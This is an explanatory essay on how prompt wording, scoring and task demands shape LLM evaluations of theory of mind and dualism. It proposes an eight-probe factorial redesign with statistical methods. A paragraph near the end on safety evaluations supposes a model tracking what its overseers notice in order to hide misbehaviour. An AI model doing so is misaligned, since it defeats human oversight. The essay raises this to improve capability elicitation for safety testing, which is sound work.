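Suppose the lean is −7 and the evidence ranges from −1 for some traits to +1 for others. The log odds then run from −8 to −6, so the probability of "yes" runs from 0.0003 to 0.0025. Every written answer is "no" and every score rounds to 0.00, even though the model distinguishes between the traits.

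Three-year-olds who assume that beliefs are true may have a default of this kind. LLaMA2's lean towards "didn't know" in the faux pas stories fits this pattern well, because stories in which the speaker did know revealed it. GPT-3.5's answers to V5 also fit, if the stray effect size in the published table is correct.

A dispute about grammar shows how a model's default answer can affect conclusions about its ability. In 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked three language models whether sentences were grammatical, and reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the models had low accuracy, gave unstable answers and were biased towards "yes". Hu, Mahowald and three co-authors replied in the same journal in 2024. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) describes how the reply turned the test materials into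 pairs of sentences that differ in grammaticality. Comparing the probabilities that the models gave the two sentences showed grammatical knowledge that their answers to the questions had not.

A tendency to answer "yes" can't affect this comparison, because the comparison never requires that answer. Hu and Levy had found a related effect. Accuracy rose for every model that was above chance when their prompt showed both sentences and asked which was better, instead of asking about one at a time.

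But choosing between two sentences is also an easier task, because a model can rank them correctly without having a settled boundary between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Both sides can therefore be right, one about how the models answered and the other about the information in their probabilities.

Whether a model leans towards "yes" or "no" seems to depend on the particular combination of model and question. In work from 2025 and 2026, Braun found a lean towards "no", and Hasan and colleagues found leans in both directions, which doesn't support a general bias towards "yes".

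### A category word brings its own associations

Words such as "thought" appear in some contexts much more than others, and a model learns those patterns whether or not they suit the item in the question. This best explains GPT-3.5's answers to V1 and V3, where the label "thought" produced a "no" even when the question named no trait.

Berent and Sansiveri tested each label and each trait separately, but they didn't pair traits with mismatched labels. Calling anger a "thought", or calling the ability to tell right from wrong an "action", would show how far the label can override the trait. If the score for anger were then close to the score for "a thought" alone, the label would account for nearly all of the score.

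"Thinks" works in a similar way in the false-belief stories. The researchers did test the word where it didn't belong, by using it about Marta, who had moved the object herself, and it still influenced the model's answers.

An association should also become stronger as a model learns more about how people use words. Consistent with this, Trott and colleagues found that the choice of ending affected larger models more, which is hard to explain as confusion.

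### A premise is missing

Some questions depend on a fact that the text leaves out, so the reader has to supply it. A reader who supplies a different fact will give an answer that fits a different situation, which can push scores far below chance. In SimpleToM, GPT-4o judged Mary as if she knew the chips were moldy, which would be right if she had known. V5 also leaves out a premise, since it never puts John in the scanner.

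The obvious test is to add the premise, but the added sentence may reveal part of the answer. This happened when Pi and colleagues told GPT-4 that Anna recognized what was in the container.

Research with children shows that stating the premise doesn't always help much. In some of the studies that Wellman and colleagues pooled, the researcher told the child what a character thought and then asked what the character thought. Stating or picturing the belief raised scores, but it brought the youngest children only up to chance.

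### The format adds demands of its own

Hu and Frank separate the difficulty of a task from its *demands*, which are the parts that have nothing to do with the ability under test. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult. Turning the sums into word problems adds a demand, because the person also has to interpret a story. They predicted that extra demands would hurt weaker models more than stronger ones, just as they hurt younger children more than older ones.

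The researchers tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they either had each model produce the answer or scored it on which of the listed answers it assigned the highest probability. For word prediction and grammar, they either asked the model a question or compared probabilities directly.

The less demanding method generally gave better results, but its advantage shrank as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant for three of the four tasks. The exception was a set of trick problems, such as working out the price of a coat, on which larger models were more likely to prefer the tempting wrong answer. In the Pythia family of models, the advantage also shrank little or not at all on several tasks. In a separate test on OLMo 7B, the less demanding method revealed abilities earlier in training.

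Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this trend, although they don't test it in the same way. The largest models Song and colleagues tested were more accurate about grammar when asked. In Trott and colleagues' study, instruction-tuned models did slightly better on average with a question than with an unfinished sentence. So reading probabilities isn't always the best way to find out what a model can do, especially if developers have trained it to answer questions.

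The trend also helps to rule out task demands as the cause. If V5 were too demanding, it should have affected GPT-3 more than GPT-3.5, which did better on nearly everything in the pretests. Instead, GPT-3.5 answered "no" to every trait, while GPT-3's scores stayed above 0.6. The effect of "thinks" also grew with model size, so it doesn't look like a problem of demands either.

The best case for this cause is the disagreement between the two studies over Llama-3.1-8B's judgment scores on SimpleToM. They used the same stories but different prompts and scoring, though even here it isn't obvious which format was less demanding. Hu and Frank admit that the idea is informal, and that researchers know much less about what makes a task demanding for a language model than for a child.

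### Training has fixed a reply

Developers train models to give set answers to some questions. Unlike a general default, these answers depend on the topic. The models in Kaiser and Enderby's study said "yes" to questions about human consciousness and "no" to the same questions about themselves, so they weren't just defaulting to "no".

Comparing versions of the same model is the most direct test, but it is possible only when the developer publishes them. OLMo 2's developer does, so Šekrst could trace the model's denials of consciousness to a particular stage of training. For commercial models, researchers usually have to describe the property without naming it and see whether the stock reply disappears. This is weaker evidence, since the new description may change the question or prompt role-play.

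GPT-4's "it is unclear" in the faux pas test may be another trained reply, as Strachan and colleagues suggested. Even when an earlier version of a model is available, its answers aren't necessarily more accurate. A base model asked about its inner life may continue the text as a human would.

### What happens inside the model

Different processes can produce the same answers. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead passes if it sees its reflection and touches the dot. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass without recognizing itself. Hu and colleagues think this explains why researchers disagree about whether language models understand minds. Those who say yes mostly rely on models giving the same answers as people, while those who say no alter the test stories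 to find out whether the process is the same.

Researchers can study the process more directly by looking at a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a text and replying. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The model then reads a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." The researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations to tell whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

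Classifiers identified whether the statement was true with 95% accuracy, even for a model with only 70 million parameters. They were less accurate about Noor's belief, at around 80% for Llama-2-13B and 60% for Pythia-12B. But when Llama-2-13B was asked about characters' beliefs, it answered correctly only 44% of the time when the belief was false and 52% when it was true. Its activations seem to have contained information that its answers didn't reflect, although the classifiers and the questions tested slightly different things.

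Bortoletto and colleagues then varied the prompt. Adding random tokens or an irrelevant statement made it harder for classifiers to identify the character's belief from the model's activations. Specifying that the statement being judged was about the end of the story generally made it harder too, although it should have made the task clearer. Stating the character's initial belief made it easier. None of these changes had much effect on how accurately the classifiers identified what was true.

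A model's internal activations depend on the prompt, so wording can have an effect well before the model produces its answer. Researchers therefore can't avoid wording effects by measuring activations instead of answers.

The researchers also changed the model's activations to see whether its answers would improve. They took the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers to questions about beliefs, and added it to the activations while the model answered new questions. For characters with false beliefs, Llama-2-70B's accuracy rose from 87% to 97% on questions about what the character believed, and from 52% to 80% on questions about what the character would do. The gain on actions is more interesting because the added difference came only from questions about beliefs.

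This supports the view that models can have knowledge they don't use when predicting behaviour. But it doesn't prove it, because a pattern made from right and wrong answers adds information about which answers are right. Worked examples in a prompt have the same problem.

### How a model answers a false-belief question

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, November 2026) traces how two open models get false-belief questions right. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then Bob moves it to Juniper Lane. The question is where Alice would go to find the truck.

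They studied *attention heads*, the components that let a model use information from earlier in the text. They recorded one head's output while the model read a story, then substituted it for the same head's output on a matching story. If the model's preferred answer changed as predicted, that head was helping to produce the answer. They did most of this work on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 heads.

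One group of attention heads, in layers 29 to 35, responded to whether Alice's belief was out of date. A largely separate group, mostly in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the location. When two stories differed in both respects, the sum of the two groups' separate effects closely predicted their combined effect (r = 0.98).

The first group isn't specific to beliefs. Sahin and colleagues replaced Alice with a photograph of the truck, taken before or after it moved. They also used short computer programs in which a copy of a list keeps an old value after the original list changes. Similar heads were important in all three tasks. The signal from the photograph task changed answers about Alice by 23.2 in log odds, slightly more than the 20.9 from the belief stories' own signal, each compared with a random change of the same size. Signals transferred less well to the photograph and program tasks. On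 the programs, the signal from the belief stories had only 36% of the effect of the programs' own signal.

A model can therefore pass a false-belief test by detecting that something is out of date, whether or not that thing is a mind. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out further mechanisms specific to beliefs. Their stories were also simple and came from only three templates. They note that in an earlier study of much more varied stories, selected to be hard for models, GPT-4o got only 9% right. The mechanism they found may not explain how models handle stories like those.

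### "Does not represent it" or "does not report it"?

The two groups of heads suggest a way to find where a model fails when it answers correctly with one wording and wrongly with another. If the signal that Alice's belief is out of date disappears under the second wording, the model isn't representing that fact when it answers. If the signal remains but the model retrieves the wrong location, the failure comes at a later step.

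Sahin and colleagues didn't compare wordings in this way. Their food truck question asks where Alice would go, so it is closer to the "looks for" ending than to "thinks". The word "thinks" may strengthen the out-of-date signal by itself, even when the character saw everything. That would explain why models choose the original location after "Marta thinks", and researchers could test it on the same open model.

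For now, internal evidence is better at showing that a model represents something than at showing that it doesn't. The strongest example is Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' work on injected concepts, in which the model's middle layers registered injections that its answers almost never reported.

When a classifier finds nothing, the information may be in a different layer or in a form that a simple classifier can't read. A successful classifier may have detected the model's usual reply instead of what the model treats as true, as with Kaiser and Enderby's best classifier. A stronger test is to change the activations and check whether the answers change, which shows whether the model uses the information.

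None of this can establish what happened in V5. OpenAI never gave outside researchers access to GPT-3.5's activations, so the only evidence is the probabilities that Berent and Sansiveri recorded.

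## How to design a test that does not hang on one phrasing

Researchers can't rerun the brain-scan questions on the original GPT-3.5, but they could run a better version of the experiment on a current model. The new version would need to separate three features that Berent and Sansiveri's wordings mixed together: whether the question names the trait or says "this", whether the text describes the scan, and whether it includes a category label.

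### Eight probes

Each feature has two settings, which gives eight combinations. A *factorial design* tests all of them.

| Trait | Scan described? | Label? | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Yes | No | John can tell right from wrong. Suppose we scan John's brain with fMRI while he is doing so. Will telling right from wrong show up in his brain scan? |
| "This" | Yes | No | John can tell right from wrong. Suppose we scan John's brain with fMRI while he is doing so. Will this show up in his brain scan? |
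| Named | No | No | John can tell right from wrong. Will telling right from wrong show up in his brain scan? |
| "This" | No | No | John can tell right from wrong. Will this show up in his brain scan? |
| Named | Yes | Yes | John can tell right from wrong, which is a kind of thought. Suppose we scan John's brain with fMRI while he is doing so. Will telling right from wrong show up in his brain scan? |
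| "This" | Yes | Yes | John can tell right from wrong, which is a kind of thought. Suppose we scan John's brain with fMRI while he is doing so. Will this show up in his brain scan? |
| Named | No | Yes | John can tell right from wrong, which is a kind of thought. Will telling right from wrong show up in his brain scan? |
| "This" | No | Yes | John can tell right from wrong, which is a kind of thought. Will this show up in his brain scan? |

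The probes in the first and fourth rows are light rewordings of V4 and V5, respectively. The other six are new.

In V1, the label came straight after "this", so it may also have helped the model interpret "this". Here the label is in the opening sentence, so adding it leaves the question unchanged. The label may have less influence there, so researchers should also run the original V1, V4 and V5 to connect the new results to the old ones. They should also try replacing "a kind of thought" with "a kind of ability", which adds the same number of words without a category.

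The scan sentence still combines two details, that John is in the scanner and that he is using the trait at the time. An extra probe that drops "while he is doing so" would separate them.

### What the comparisons would show

A question without labels can either name the trait or not, and either describe the scan or not, which gives four combinations. GPT-3.5 leaned towards "yes" on V4, which does both, and answered "no" on V5, which does neither. Testing the other two combinations would narrow down why the answers differed.

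| What produced the "no" answers | Trait named, no scan described | "This", scan described |
|---|---|---|
| The pronoun alone | Yes | No |
| The missing scan sentence alone | No | Yes |
| Only the two together | Yes | Yes |
| Either one is enough | No | No |

Adding the label allows more comparisons. A *main effect* is the average change in the answers when one factor changes. An *interaction* occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another. The kind of trait (epistemic or not) is a fourth factor, and it matters most for the question about dualism.

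| Effect | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Reference | "This" changes how readily the model says "yes", whatever the trait |
| Scan | Describing the scan does so, which suggests a missing premise |
| Label | Any category word does so |
| Reference × scan | "This" matters more (or less) when the text doesn't describe the scan |
| Reference × label | The label strengthens or weakens the effect of "this" |
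| Scan × label | The label matters more (or less) when the text doesn't describe the scan |
| Reference × scan × label | The label changes how far the scan sentence makes up for the pronoun |
| Kind of trait | The model treats epistemic traits differently on average |
| Kind of trait × any of the first seven | The wording changes the gap between the two kinds of trait |

If the gap appears only with a label, the model is probably responding to the word "thought" rather than the traits. If the word "this" lowers all the scores equally on the log-odds scale, it has changed the model's response bias but not the gap.

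The analysis should use log odds because probabilities near zero can make an interaction appear where there is none. Suppose the log odds of "yes" are 2 on V4, and that "this" and the missing scan sentence each lower them by 4. The log odds are then −2 with one change and −6 with both, so the two effects add up without interacting. But the probability of "yes" falls from 0.88 to 0.12 with one change and to 0.002 with both, so whichever change comes first appears to have a much larger effect.

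### Paraphrases and the statistical model

The eight probes include only one wording of each combination. A researcher should write several paraphrases of the shared text, such as "appear in" for "show up in", and use each one in all eight probes. With eight paraphrases and the original 80 traits, this comes to 5,120 questions.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) recommends using six to ten paraphrases and having two experts confirm beforehand that the paraphrases are equivalent. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires paraphrases to keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring the same. "Could a doctor tell from his brain scan that he knows right from wrong?" would not meet these requirements, because it asks what someone could infer from the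 scan.

Both use a *mixed-effects model*, which estimates the effects of interest while allowing for differences between items and between wordings. For the brain-scan questions, it could be:

log odds of "yes" = reference × scan × label × kind of trait + trait + paraphrase + remainder

The first term stands for all the main effects and interactions of the four factors. "Trait" and "paraphrase" are *random effects*, which means that the model treats the 80 traits and eight paraphrases as samples from larger sets. In the notation of lme4, a package for the statistical language R, this is:

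`log_odds ~ reference*scan*label*kind + (1 + reference + scan + label | trait) + (1 + reference + scan + label + kind | paraphrase)`

The brackets let each factor's effect vary by trait and by paraphrase. Eight paraphrases are too few to estimate everything in the last bracket well, so researchers would probably have to simplify it, for example by assuming that its terms are uncorrelated.

*New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions that the set represents. The second has a larger margin of error because the set is only a sample of that range. The same reasoning applies to wordings, so a result for V4 alone covers only one sentence pattern, however many traits the researchers put into it.

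A simplified formula shows how much this matters. Let N be the number of traits, split evenly between the two kinds, and P the number of paraphrases. The uncertainty in the gap is roughly:

variance of the gap = 4 × (variance between traits) / N + (variance of the gap between paraphrases) / P

Suppose the two variances are 1 and 0.25. With 80 traits and one wording, the standard error is √(0.05 + 0.25), or about 0.55. Using 800 traits lowers it only to 0.50. Keeping the 80 traits and using eight paraphrases lowers it to 0.29.

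Running the same prompt again helps even less, because repeated runs can't reveal an error that every run shares. Kishore simulated models rating pieces of writing. Repeated runs of one prompt on one model had an agreement of 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect, but the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 when Kishore counted other acceptable prompts and models as sources of error. Five runs of the same prompt and model raised this to 0.78, while four ratings from two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions.

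### Controls

The eight probes would show which words change the answers. Researchers would need controls to find out why.

Some questions should reverse the meaning of "yes". For example, the last sentence could be "Will his brain scan look the same with or without this?" Someone who thinks the trait shows up in the brain should say "yes" to the original and "no" to this one. A model that says "no" to both is at least partly following a response bias. If the bias is equally strong in both questions, the log odds of "yes" separate it from the content of the answers:

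content = (original − reversed) / 2

bias = (original + reversed) / 2

If a model's log odds of answering "yes" are −6 when asked whether a trait is present and −8 when asked whether it is absent, the model writes "no" both times. Half the difference between the two scores is +1, which is the content of the answers, a slight lean towards the trait being present. Their average is −7, which is the bias towards "no" under either wording.

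The test also needs questions with known answers in the same format. In Berent and Sansiveri's pretest, a model could answer correctly just from whether John was dead. A better set would keep the final question the same and make the answer depend on the trait. For example, the answer to "Will this show up in a video of his face?" is "yes" if John can smile and "no" if he can wiggle his toes. A model that doesn't use the first sentence can't distinguish these cases, although a model might succeed by associating smiles with faces. If a model fails these questions under one wording, that is a good reason not to interpret its answers about thoughts under that wording.

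Researchers can check how the model reads the pronoun by giving it the same text and asking what "this" refers to. They should ask in a separate conversation, because the question might change the model's next answer. The reply is only a rough guide, since models sometimes register a referent that they fail to name when asked, but it still helps distinguish a model that finds no referent from one that takes "this" to mean John's ability.

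People should read the same words as the model, with each person seeing only one of the eight versions so that they don't notice what changes. Berent and Sansiveri did this for V5 but not for the other four brain-scan wordings, so we don't know how much people's answers would change between V4 and V5. If people shift as much as the model does, the two versions are probably different questions.

Finally, researchers should score the answers in more than one way. They could compare the log odds with the written yes/no answers, and with open-ended replies that a person or another model classifies. Model graders need checking, because the UK's AI Security Institute reports that they tend to favour longer replies and replies from models in their own family.

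### Is sensitivity to wording an artefact of scoring?

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with thousands of paraphrased instructions, and concluded that we can learn very little from results on a single instruction. The paper also reports a smaller test on OpenAI models, including the GPT-3.5 model from the brain-scan study. In some of the most extreme examples, a small change in punctuation greatly changed that model's accuracy. When it was asked which of two words had more letters, putting quotation marks around the words lowered its accuracy from 60% to 14%. On a question about rhymes, replacing a comma with a colon raised its accuracy from 48% to 90%.

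Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. A rigid scoring method can miss a right answer that the model expresses in an unexpected form, and some prompts produce such answers more often than others. When they scored Google's Gemma 2 on one set of science questions by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation was 0.005 when another model judged the written answers instead.

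This is strong evidence that scoring can exaggerate the effect of wording, but a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Human graders checked a sample of the replies and found that, for 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 prompts changed whether the answer was right. Such changes would matter for the brain-scan test, which depends on how the model treats particular traits.

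More recent work suggests that the kind of change matters a lot. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that changes that preserve meaning can account for up to half of the variation in whether a model's answers are right. But those changes included typos, odd spacing and extra characters, and the figure could include some random variation because the researchers ran each test once. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst paraphrase lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for the worst typo or spacing change. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 points to paraphrases.

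The wording of a prompt can also matter much less than other choices. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the wording of the instructions to the grading models accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average result, while the choice of grading model accounted for 43.8%.

Most of these tests have right answers, which may make the models' replies more stable. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared factual questions with questions about values and opinions, which are closer to the brain-scan questions. Consistency, the share of prompt versions that got a model's most common answer, averaged 0.849 on factual questions and 0.787 on value and opinion questions. Changing the order of the options had by far the largest effect. Across paraphrases, consistency on the value and opinion questions was still 0.888.

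Consistency isn't always a good sign, though. GPT-3.5 answered "no" to every version of every afterlife question, which would earn a perfect consistency score. A researcher should report consistency alongside sensitivity on the questions with known answers.

Scoring probably doesn't explain the difference between V4 and V5. Berent and Sansiveri had checked that the model's replies began with "yes" or "no", so they weren't missing answers in some other form. In the redesigned experiment, the paraphrases show how much ordinary rewording changes the answers. If replacing the trait with "this" changes them much more, the model isn't just sensitive to any change in the text.

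### Reporting results across wordings

On V1 to V5, GPT-3.5's gaps between the two kinds of trait were 0.82, 0.02, 0.99, 0.20 and 0.00. A team that used only one version could have reported anything from no bias (V5) to nearly total bias (V3).

The mean gap is (0.82 + 0.02 + 0.99 + 0.20 + 0.00) / 5, or about 0.41. No wording produced a gap close to this, so the mean is misleading without the range. There is a good case for leaving out V2 and V3 because they don't name a trait, which would make the mean 0.34.

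The spread across wordings also widens the margin of error. Based on its published t value, V1 alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.92, but that interval accounts only for the choice of traits, and three of the other four gaps are far below it. Treating the five gaps as a sample of possible wordings gives an interval of −0.17 to 0.98. This is a rough calculation, because Berent and Sansiveri chose the wordings to differ in particular ways and the scores can't go above 1.

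| Summary | GPT-3.5's gap | Question it answers | Equivalent question on a test with right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.41 | What gap would we expect from one of these wordings picked at random? | How well does the model usually do? |
| Smallest | 0.00 | Does the gap appear under every wording? | How badly could it do if someone phrases the question unluckily? |
| Largest | 0.99 | Does any wording produce a gap? | How well can it do with the right prompt? |

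Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the mean for developers reporting a model's general performance, and the maximum for those building an application around one fixed prompt. The worst case matters more when users write their own questions. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes research by Cao and colleagues in which even strong models did much worse on their worst prompts, which the researchers often couldn't predict.

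A bigger gap on the brain-scan questions doesn't mean a more accurate answer, so a full report should give the results for each of the eight probes, including the average log odds for each kind of trait and the model's d' and response bias on the known-answer questions. It should also say how much the gap varied between paraphrases.

### What a failure and a success can show

A floor effect under one wording doesn't show that the model can't tell the items apart. Testing more wordings helps, because another one might reveal a difference. Success under one wording can also mislead, because the wording may have given the answer away, and better controls help rule that out.

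Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model distinguishes the two kinds of trait. Suppose also that 40% of reasonable wordings would reveal the distinction if the model makes it, and that 5% would produce the same pattern through a cue if it doesn't. One success would then raise the probability that the model makes the distinction to 89%. One failure would lower it only to 39%, and three independent failures would lower it to 20%. If all three wordings use "this", they may share a problem, which would make the failures even weaker evidence.

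These numbers depend on good controls. If cues produced the pattern in 40% of wordings, a model that doesn't make the distinction would succeed at least as often as one that does, so a success would not be evidence of the distinction. The large gap on V3, for example, depended entirely on a cue, because V3 contained no traits.

In safety evaluations, missing an ability usually does more harm than wrongly finding one. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can keep track of what its overseers have noticed, which would help it hide misbehaviour. If they try one wording and the model fails, its developer might release it without the precautions it needs. The evaluators should report the best result from several wordings, and also try reminders, worked examples and brief extra training. If all of these fail, the evaluators have shown only that these methods didn't bring out the ability,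 as Saxena and colleagues point out about their own attempts. They still need controls, since a cue could make a model look more dangerous than it is and lead to unnecessary precautions.

### Choosing wordings before seeing the results

Testing many wordings makes it easier to find one that gives the answer a researcher wants. If there is no real effect and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

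*One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared six embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, with about 40 prompts for each task. Choosing the prompts selectively could put any of the six in first place, including models that came last with the default prompts. In a study cited by Messing, Baumann and colleagues examined research that uses language models to label data. Changing the model or prompt led to wrong conclusions for 31% of the hypotheses they tested. Choosing these settings deliberately could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

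The simplest remedy is for researchers to commit to their wordings and analysis in advance and publish every result. Berent and Sansiveri did publish the results for all five wordings, which is why readers can see the problem with V5.

Researchers who need to search for a good prompt can hold some items back and check the chosen prompt on them, as Mizrahi and colleagues advise. In the brain-scan study, researchers could choose a wording using 40 of the traits and report its results on the other 40. This would show whether the wording works on new traits. To find out whether the result depends on the wording, they would also have to hold back some paraphrases.

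### Whether the test measures dualism

A result can stay the same under every paraphrase and still not mean what researchers think it means. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks for language models. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). For 27% of the benchmarks, the creators chose at least some of the material because it was easy to get, and many benchmarks had unclear or disputed definitions of what they tested.

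Kishore's simulation shows that ratings can be reliable and still biased. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into the simulation. The average rating over four prompts and three models was still highly reliable and correlated with human ratings at 0.88, so neither check revealed the bias. It appeared only when Kishore tested whether the models rewarded length more than people did.

All eight brain-scan probes could share a flaw of this kind. A model trained on many statements that scanners can't read thoughts might give epistemic traits lower scores under every wording, even if it doesn't treat them as less physical in general. Researchers should therefore also ask about something other than scans, such as whether each trait would carry over to an exact replica of John's body. If the model is following the dualist pattern, the same traits should get lower scores on that question too.

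### Models that other researchers can retest

A well-designed test is less useful if nobody can repeat it. Berent and Sansiveri used a model that OpenAI later withdrew, and so did Trott and colleagues in their earlier false-belief study. That is partly why Trott and colleagues used 41 open-weight models in 2026. Anyone who has saved a copy of an open-weight model can run the same version years later. Researchers can also check its size and examine its activations, and for some models they can search the training data for the test questions.

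A commercial model can also change while it is still available. Hu and colleagues warn that developers may use new test questions to update a model, and that the model can then pass those questions without handling similar problems any differently. Researchers studying the leading commercial models still have to test them directly. Kishore advises them to record the exact version and date and to keep the raw outputs. Running the same eight probes on an open-weight model would give other researchers at least one set of results they could reproduce.
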